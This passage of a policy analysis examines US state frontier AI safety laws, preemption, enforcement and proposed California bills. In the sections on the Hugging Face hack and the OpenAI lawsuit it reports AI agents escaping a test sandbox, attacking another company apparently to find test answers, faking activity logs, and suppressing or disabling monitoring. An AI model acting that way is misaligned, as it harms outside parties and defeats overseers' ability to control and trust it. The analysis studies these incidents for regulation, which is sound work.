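The executive order emphasizes a different argument, that varying state laws hurt startups. This argument is weaker against frontier safety laws, because their main duties apply only to large frontier developers and the three laws are very similar. It is stronger against laws on high-risk decisions, which apply to many more businesses and on which Colorado, Texas and California have chosen quite different rules. But the June draft would not have preempted laws on the use of AI, so it would have overridden the more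 uniform frontier safety laws and left most of the variation between states in place.

Supporters of state action point out that Congress has debated AI for years without passing a general law. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling" and prevent states from responding to new harms. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought its preemption so broad that it was worse than no law. State laws also protect against changes in federal policy. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025 (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”*, 2025), and a later president could revoke Trump's.

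A federal minimum standard would address many of these objections, because Congress could have dangerous models tested and blocked while states kept stricter rules. But companies would not get the single standard they want. As a compromise, Congress could override a state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force, so that there is no gap between the two.

Any of these arrangements will need support from both parties. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The new Congress could produce a federal standard, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue. Trump can veto a bill that leaves stronger state laws standing, and Democratic leaders can refuse to hold a vote on one that overrides them.

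## Which provisions survive and why

Legislators cut many of the same provisions from the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas, even though the laws cover different subjects. Four of the five states dropped a duty of reasonable care, or something close to it, but kept some duty to inform the public, the state or the people affected.

### Comparing the laws with earlier texts

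The table compares each law with an earlier text:

- **California:** SB 1047, as the legislature sent it to Governor Newsom in 2024, with SB 53 of 2025. These were separate bills, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the later law.
- **New York:** the March 2025 print of the RAISE Act with the 2026 amendment.
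- **Illinois:** California's SB 53 with SB 315. SB 315 began as a placeholder, so it had no earlier duties of its own to compare.
- **Colorado:** SB 24-205, as enacted in 2024, with SB 26-189 of 2026.
- **Texas:** HB 1709, filed in December 2024, with HB 149 of 2025.

A provision is *kept* if its main duty stayed about as strong or became stronger, and *weakened* if that duty now covers less, requires less or is harder to enforce. It is *removed* if it appears only in the earlier text, *added* if it appears only in the later text, and *never present* if it appears in neither. In the Texas column, *not in law* means that HB 149 lacks the provision, whether or not HB 1709 had it.

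Employees' lawsuits over retaliation count as whistleblower protection, and assessments of catastrophic risk count as part of a framework.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Weakened | Weakened | Kept | Never present | Not in law |
| Incident reports | Weakened | Weakened | Kept | Removed | Not in law |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Removed | Weakened | Never present | Not in law |
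| Notice to consumers | Never present | Never present | Never present | Weakened | Weakened |
| Explanation and appeal | Never present | Never present | Never present | Weakened | Not in law |
| Impact assessments | Never present | Never present | Never present | Removed | Removed |
| Outside audits | Removed | Removed | Added | Never present | Not in law |
| Duty of care | Removed | Removed | Never present | Removed | Removed |
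| Limits on release | Removed | Removed | Never present | Never present | Weakened |
| Shutdown capability | Removed | Never present | Never present | Never present | Not in law |
| Private suits | Never present | Never present | Never present | Never present | Not in law |
| New regulator | Removed | Added | Never present | Never present | Not in law |
| Public computing | Kept | Never present | Removed | Never present | Not in law |
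| Study bodies | Never present | Never present | Never present | Never present | Kept |

Excluding Illinois, the earlier texts contained 25 of these provisions. Legislators removed 14, weakened eight and kept three: California's whistleblower protection, California's plan for a public computing cluster, and the Texas advisory council. The last two put no duty on companies.

Some of these marks are debatable, including the one that counts safety frameworks as weakened. The March 2025 version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* required a safety protocol to specify "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. The final law requires only a detailed description of how the company handles that risk. SB 1047 also tied its protocol to a safety standard that SB 53 lacks. However, companies must still publish and follow their frameworks. A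 coder who marked the frameworks as kept would count five provisions kept, six weakened and the same 14 removed.

Illinois's whistleblower section looks like California's but gives employees less protection. The Illinois General Assembly's text leaves out California's rules on attorney's fees, court orders and the employer's burden of proof, and it doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a penalty. An employee punished for speaking up would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) nevertheless finds that Illinois generally chose the more robust version of each provision, and gives whistleblower protection as an example.

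Traces of the duty of care remain in three laws. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The findings in SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The attorney general can't penalize a company for ignoring a finding, which only explains why legislators passed a law.

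### A small and unusual sample

Five laws are too few to establish a general rule. New York and Illinois took most of their text from California, so the three frontier laws are closer to one case than to three. The Illinois column also shows what legislators copied rather than what survived opposition in Illinois.

These bills are famous largely because powerful groups fought over them, so the table probably exaggerates how much a typical AI law loses before it passes. It also leaves out every bill that did not become law, including Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025, which failed even though it was mainly a transparency bill by the time the Senate passed it.

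A fairer test would follow bills from the start, predicting which provisions will survive and checking later. Researchers could do this now with bills like those in Michigan and Massachusetts, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes with the three frontier laws in an emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

### Do provisions survive when they cost little?

Cost explains much of what happened in Colorado. Legislators dropped the risk management program and yearly assessment and kept only the notice, which can be a link near an application form and is much cheaper to provide. Cost may also help explain why New York could add an oversight office, since large developers must pay for it.

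But legislators also removed inexpensive duties. New York's whistleblower section mainly required developers to post a notice and not to silence or punish employees. Colorado's bill would have required companies to report discrimination to the attorney general only if they found it. Illinois, meanwhile, added a yearly audit, which is probably one of the most expensive duties in its law.

The burden also depends on the company's size. An audit that cost $1 million (an invented figure) would take 0.2% of a company's $500 million annual revenue. A $20,000 assessment could be a heavier burden for a 60-person employer.

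A ban on releasing dangerous models is hard to square with the explanation that low-cost provisions survive. The ban costs a developer almost nothing if its model is clearly safe, but delaying a major release could cost it far more than paperwork does. If that possible loss counts as a cost, the explanation covers many more of the results, but it then says little more than that companies resist rules that could hurt them.

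### Do provisions survive when companies already follow them?

The requirement to publish frameworks fits this explanation best. New York's findings repeat California's statement that major developers already published such frameworks. Both laws let a developer put its transparency report in a *system card* or *model card*, a document that describes a model and often its safety tests. A company that already publishes one may need to add only a few items.

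According to the same findings, not all developers disclosed enough, so even the framework duty required more than some companies were doing. The findings don't describe reporting incidents to a state agency as existing practice, but all three frontier laws require it.

SB 1047's shutdown duty is a clearer counterexample to this explanation. A company that runs a model on its own servers can presumably already switch it off, so a duty limited to copies the developer controlled should have been easy to keep, but SB 53 does not include it.

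Illinois required outside audits of whether AI developers follow their own rules. Such audits were less familiar than model testing, which some developers had already hired experts to do.

### Disclosure duties and permission rules

A *disclosure duty* requires a company to reveal what it does, for example by publishing the results of a safety test. A *permission rule* lets a company act only if it meets a standard or gets approval. A ban on releasing a model that fails a safety test is a permission rule.

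This distinction accounts for most of the frontier results. California and New York kept the requirements for frameworks and incident reports but dropped the limits on release. DLA Piper describes the three frontier laws as focused on transparency and reporting "rather than substantive restrictions".

The distinction works less well in Colorado, where legislators removed several disclosures. Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general or give the principal reasons for a decision. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that the rewrite also dropped the requirement to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Colorado kept human review, which goes beyond disclosure because the reviewer must have the power to change the decision.

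New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register, which is formally a requirement to get permission, but neither law lets the agency reject a registration statement because a model is dangerous.

Texas kept bans in HB 149, but a developer can usually comply by not intending the harm, so it doesn't have to prove that its system is safe. Texas also requires health care providers to tell patients when their care involves AI, but HB 149 doesn't require most other businesses to make a similar disclosure.

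### Do provisions survive when they create no new liability?

Sponsors seem to have expected companies to fear lawsuits. None of the earlier California, New York or Colorado texts let members of the public sue. The frontier AI bills that followed SB 1047 in California, New York and Michigan left out some of its most disputed parts, including liability for developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The row on private suits can't show whether a right to sue would have survived, because sponsors left it out from the start. New Hampshire's SB 657, which is not in the table, offers some evidence, since a committee removed a right to sue from it.

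The surviving laws create liability. California's, for example, imposes penalties and lets employees sue over retaliation. Holland & Knight (2026) describes Colorado's rules on who pays for discrimination as a new liability framework. The March 2025 print of New York's bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability and required courts to look past corporate structures set up to avoid it. New York dropped both provisions, but Colorado adopted a similar provision on contracts a year later.

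Texas's penalties are also large for a state known for light regulation. A violation that a company can't fix costs between $80,000 and $200,000, and a continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. Companies may accept penalties this large because the state's intent standard and 60-day period for fixing problems make them easier to avoid.

### Why audits don't fit

Audit requirements are the hardest case for all four explanations. California and New York removed them, while Illinois added them. An audit's cost, its unfamiliarity, its status as a disclosure duty and the liability it creates were broadly similar in all three states, so these factors can't explain the opposite results unless the states differed in some other way.

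The most important difference was that Illinois's auditor doesn't have to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. This suggests a fifth explanation, that provisions survive when the state doesn't decide how safe an AI system must be. It fits the removal of the duty of care and release limits, the different results for audits, and the survival of New York's registration rule, which looks strict but sets no safety standard.

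The explanation doesn't fit every provision. New York's whistleblower section, Colorado's discrimination reports and California's shutdown duty all disappeared, even though none required the state to set a new safety standard. The explanation also comes from the same cases it explains, so its close fit isn't an independent test.

New York's S 1169, which combines a duty of reasonable care with independent audits, could provide one. If it became law with both intact, that would be strong evidence against the fifth explanation. Its failure would be weaker evidence for that explanation, because bills fail for many reasons.

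### What a disclosure duty can do

A disclosure duty can turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer can still drop the promise beforehand, but it must publish its reasons.

Disclosure can also preserve evidence. Developers in all three states must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. The frontier laws also leave duties under other laws in place. Someone harmed by a model might use a published framework in an ordinary negligence case to argue that the developer knew about the danger, though it is uncertain how much weight a court would give that argument.

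Legislators can use the states' yearly reports to write later laws. In New York and Illinois, the reports on incidents must include any recommended changes to the law. Illinois also requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

The incident reports may contain little useful detail. Few companies train frontier models, officials publish only anonymized summaries, and most of the incidents listed in the definition involve actual harm. A report with no incidents could mean that models were safe, that companies missed a problem, or that a serious near miss fell outside the definition.

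### What a disclosure duty can't do

A disclosure duty doesn't set a minimum standard of safety, and the frontier laws don't limit how much risk a developer may accept. In a hypothetical case, one developer's framework forbids a release if the company estimates more than a 1% chance of a catastrophe, while another's allows a release at 20%. Both companies can comply if they publish their rules, follow them and describe the risk honestly.

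Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the attorney general could have argued that a 20% chance was an unreasonable risk and asked a court to stop the release. The 2026 amendment leaves no basis for that argument.

Colorado's notice requirement also sets no maximum error rate for tenant-screening programs, though a tenant who asks for human review might get her own rejection reversed. Two landlords could post the same notice even if one's program wrongly rejects 2% of suitable tenants and the other's wrongly rejects 20%.

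Disclosure can improve safety if customers, investors or legislators react to what they read. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency also holds developers to their safety commitments, but this does little good if those commitments are weak.

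## Whether state laws have changed what frontier developers do

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so it has been in force for less than a year. It has made developers' published safety promises enforceable and opened a channel for confidential reports to the state. But no developer is publicly known to have delayed, redesigned or withheld a model because a state law required it. The largest state action against a frontier developer so far, California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, cites older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances.

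### Five ways a state can influence a developer

- **Access to its market.** A developer that wants customers in a state must follow that state's rules on what it offers there, wherever it has its offices.
- **Authority over local companies.** OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California can easily demand their records and sue them.
- **Enforceable promises.** The attorney general can penalize a company that breaks its own published safety framework.
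- **Information.** Reports can warn officials of a risk in time to act, or give legislators evidence for a stricter law.
- **A template.** Other states and Congress can copy a law that companies already follow.

California has used its authority over local companies to obtain at least one commitment that SB 53 does not require. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, needed California Attorney General Rob Bonta's consent to restructure in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico, the resulting agreement requires OpenAI to keep an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Bonta had this influence because of OpenAI's nonprofit origins, so he couldn't easily repeat it with a developer that was always a business.

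### When the California effect holds

In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel used the term *California effect* for the spread of strict rules from a large market to other places. In his best-known example, California set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country, carmakers designed cars to meet them, and other states then adopted the same limits.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a similar pattern in the European Union and suggested five conditions for it. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, officials must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rules by moving, and following the strictest rule everywhere must be cheaper than making separate versions.

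Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Few developers would give up California's customers, and none would want to train a second frontier model just for them. A rule on training or testing would therefore affect the model everyone uses. It is easier to confine a rule on a chatbot's answers to one state, because a company can filter answers by the user's location.

SB 53 does less well on strictness because, as the California State Assembly's analysis noted, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer can comply without changing a model, so outside California the law spreads documents more than safer products. Anyone can read a framework on a company's website, and a company that skips a promised test has usually skipped it for all its customers, not only those in California.

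### Safety frameworks before and after the law

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so the law deserves little credit for their existence. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, and sixteen companies promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. In the summer of 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, assess risks and report serious incidents.

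SB 53 has led to at least one new document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for the law and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. This separation clarifies which promises the company accepts as legal duties, but it may make the promises in the voluntary policy harder to enforce. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to them.

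The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes if a company publishes them with its reasons.

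The law may even have encouraged them, because a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. But competition also gives companies a reason to drop a pledge to pause. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare each framework's wording before and after January 2026 and check whether the promises that became enforceable changed more than those that stayed voluntary.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

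The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

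OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. The company admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures and its experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said he didn't find the original wording ambiguous.

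Bonta's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If OpenAI's reading is accepted, a developer could resolve an ambiguity in its own favor on the day it releases a model. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke the law even though it could have lawfully changed its framework first. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called a violation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets."

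In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to check, because whether a document was published is less open to dispute than the meaning of an ambiguous sentence about autonomy.

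Bonta had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December, though he said his office was monitoring compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. Both accusations came from a watchdog that had access only to public documents. California requires no outside audit that could settle them, and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028.

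### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. It confined them to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test.

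Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's testing.

A state emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The law covers similar dangerous deception, but only when it happens outside a safety evaluation.

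Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack, and its broader definition of an incident makes that plausible. The bill would also have required yearly audits from 2026. An auditor could have found the weak sandbox or missed it, so it is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the attack.

The state might learn little even from a reportable incident. CounselStack's copy of the law lists only four things the reporting form must include: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The California Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to an online portal for these reports and for large developers' summaries of risks from internal use. Officials may have learned important facts from the summaries,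 which are confidential.

Outsiders learned about the hack mainly from the companies involved and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, wrote an independent report, but OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded.

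### What the attorney general learned with other powers

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, an ordinary investigation revealed dozens of incidents that SB 53's reporting rules had not made public.

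In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls OpenAI's safety assurances deceptive and its testing a danger to the public. The caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. The Unfair Competition Law also forbids "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

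OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has yet decided whether a dangerous test can count as a public nuisance in this way.

Boone also reports an allegation closer to what SB 53 covers. Bonta wrote that in October OpenAI had described internally deployed agents suppressing monitoring alerts and disabling monitoring. If that happened in everyday use and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI might have had to report it to the state. Outsiders can't check whether it filed a report.

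States without frontier safety laws have also acted. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter on August 4 criticizing the company for failing to confirm that its testing environment was secure. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). General laws let any state investigate after a failure, but they give developers less guidance about what to do beforehand.

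### How much a penalty matters

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

$1 million / $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2%

A company at the threshold earns that much in about 17.5 hours, and one with a hypothetical $50 billion in revenue would earn it in under 11 minutes.

A purely financial decision to follow a framework depends on more than the fine. Suppose compliance costs C, the chance of getting caught and penalized is q, the company commits n violations with a fine of F each, and public exposure costs it R in lost business. Compliance pays if:

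C < q(nF + R)

If an extra safeguard delays a release and costs the company $10 million, and the chance of a penalty is 50%, a single $1 million fine has an expected cost of only $500,000. The state would have to prove more than 20 violations before fines alone made compliance cheaper. But if exposure would also cost the company $30 million in business, the expected loss from one violation rises to 0.5 × ($1 million + $30 million), or $15.5 million, which is more than the cost of the safeguard.

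New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for a violation after the first, so a repeated failure that broke all three states' laws could cost $7 million, or 1.4% of revenue for a developer at the threshold. That total is still modest, and Illinois's framework duty doesn't begin until 2028.

The penalties in the OpenAI lawsuit depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 subscribers misled by one defendant, they would total $250 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations.

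A court order could matter more than any of these sums. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, and a company can't just pay and carry on as it can with a fine. For example, an order to test dangerous models only in properly isolated systems would change how a developer works.

### What developers changed, and why

After the hack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated testing environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. These changes to development were bigger than any publicly linked to SB 53.

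| Change | Role of state law | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety frameworks | SB 53 made them enforceable | Voluntary policies since 2023 and the EU code |
| Large developers send California risk summaries | SB 53 requires them | No obvious alternative |
| OpenAI has a binding duty to keep a safety review committee | Bonta obtained it during the restructuring | The company might have kept a committee anyway |
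| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had escaped controls | SB 53 did not cover the incidents | Hugging Face's announcement and public pressure |
| OpenAI tightened its tests and paused some training | No state law required it | The hack, though attorneys general were also demanding answers |

The risk summaries are the clearest effect of SB 53, but they are confidential, so nobody outside government can judge whether they changed a decision. A law can also prevent a bad decision without the public knowing. For example, a company's lawyers might insist on a promised safety test because skipping it is now illegal.

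OpenAI has also changed its position on the law. On August 21, ten days before the end of California's session, it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could break through another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not another incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model escaped its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub.

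Granting OpenAI's request would close the most embarrassing gap in the law but leave others open. The company had previously opposed SB 1047 and declined to support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It may have made the request because it learned from the hack, wanted to repair its reputation, or preferred to help write the new rule.

### SB 27 and its cap on computing

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026, the first day of California's 2027–28 session. Its sponsors include Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The concern is that each generation could speed up work on the next until people can no longer supervise it.

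Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* and Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describe how the bill would work:

1. Every month, large frontier developers would publish how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers.
2. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
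3. The Office of Emergency Services could limit computing for self-improvement, require a minimum share for risk mitigation, and make a company wait before using a new model internally to train others. To do so, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.
4. The office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

Suppose a developer uses 10 million chip-hours in a month, including 500,000 for risk mitigation. If the state capped self-improvement at 10% of computing and required 8% for risk mitigation, the developer could use at most 1 million chip-hours for self-improvement and would have to add 300,000 for risk mitigation. If it then doubled its total computing, the 10% cap would allow 2 million chip-hours for self-improvement. Officials would have to cut the cap to 5% to keep the limit at 1 million, which may be one reason for the quarterly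 review.

Evaluators could check the total against electricity use, cloud bills and the logs of the software that assigns work to chips. Checking the purpose of each job would be much harder. If a model writes code that both serves customers and speeds up research, the developer could report the work as either. A developer could also rent computing through a partner, or find a training method that gets more improvement from the same chips. The cap would need clear definitions of self-improvement and of whose computing counts.

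The waiting period might be easier to enforce, because an evaluator could check when a company first gave a new model access to its training systems. The wait would slow the cycle even if the company found a way to use less computing.

Becker said SB 27 would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he didn't name, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still unknown. That cost matters because California's appropriations committees hold many bills that would cost much less than a technical office to supervise frontier research. The bill would also let the state limit what developers may do, the kind of provision that California and New York removed from earlier bills.

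### Evaluators inside labs and criminal liability

SB 27 is one of more than a dozen AI bills that legislators introduced that day. Another, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). An auditor inside a lab could see a failed test or a disabled alarm when it happens, while Illinois's yearly auditor might learn of it months later.

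Accounts differ on whom these evaluators would work for. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) calls them "state evaluators". If they worked for the state, they would be more independent than private auditors whom the developer hires and pays, as in Illinois, but the state would have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

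Another proposal would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. Executives who can ignore a $1 million corporate fine would take the threat of prosecution seriously. But the threat could also make companies less willing to admit an escape, and the public learned about several of the 2026 incidents only because developers disclosed them voluntarily. Requiring companies to report escapes, and treating those that report promptly more leniently, would reduce that problem.

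KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills that would also include emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium would go further than SB 27, which would let some work on self-improving AI continue under a cap.

None of these bills had received a hearing by December 8, and the session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Focal News reports that both Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra support new AI rules, though that doesn't commit either of them to a computing cap. SB 27 does have an advantage that SB 1047 lacked, because one of its sponsors is the official who would enforce many of the state's AI laws.

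### State law as a template for Congress

OpenAI favors what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections while Congress argues, and those protections eventually become a national standard. Calvin objected that this sounded like ordinary federalism. The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

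New York and Illinois took most of their text from California, and the June 2026 draft in Congress would have made the three states' rules federal. A state can therefore extend its influence much further by providing a template for other laws than through enforcement by its attorney general.

Copying a state's law can also spread its mistakes. New York adopted California's definition of a safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not be reportable in New York either when the state's law takes effect in January 2027. If Congress copied the same definition and overrode state laws, no state could require developers to report such attacks.

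Other regulators may copy enforcement decisions too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. For example, if California interprets vague frameworks strictly, federal regulators could use its cases to interpret similar language. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group behind the law.

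### Why states may be able to steer development

A few companies do most frontier development, and several of the most important are headquartered in California. The state can question their executives, obtain their records and bring them before a local judge. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI shows that these powers can uncover information that voluntary disclosure did not.

A developer that moved its offices out of California would still have to follow the state's rules on what it offers there, and it might lose researchers who didn't want to move. A state rule can also solve a competitive problem, because companies willing to slow down may fear that their rivals won't. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. A cap that bound all five leading labs would address that worry.

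States have also acted faster than Congress. Within eleven months of Newsom signing SB 53, two more states had passed similar laws, and OpenAI, which had opposed California's first bill, was asking the state for a stronger law. If SB 27 passed in roughly its original form, California would limit how fast developers could automate their own research, rather than just record their promises.

### Why they may not

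The strict version of that argument depends on bills that haven't passed, and California has vetoed one ambitious frontier bill and weakened another. The laws in force let developers set their own safety standards. Even SB 53's reporting rule, which is meant to alert the state to danger, did not apply to one of the first publicly known cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own.

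Expertise is another weakness. California sends incident reports to an office that mainly responds to emergencies, and SB 27 would make the same office responsible for computing limits. Bonta's office is building an AI oversight program, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But officials would have to rely on data from the companies to revise a cap every three months, while those companies changed their methods. Outside evaluators can help, though lawmakers are still learning the pitfalls of mandatory audits, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

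Relocation also undermines limits on development more than rules on sales. A company could keep its California offices and customers but run its self-improvement research in data centers elsewhere. If SB 27 tried to control that research, it would be far more vulnerable than a disclosure law to a constitutional challenge or a federal law overriding it.

Models built elsewhere are the hardest problem. Lehane says open models, many of them Chinese, run only months behind the leading closed ones. Wiener, who favors regulation, says people can already download and modify countless such models. California could restrict companies that offer them commercially, but it couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded or supervise how the models are trained. If a cap slowed the five leading labs by six months and an uncovered rival was six months behind, the rival would catch up. The cap could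 still allow six months for safety work, but after that California would need other governments to adopt similar limits.
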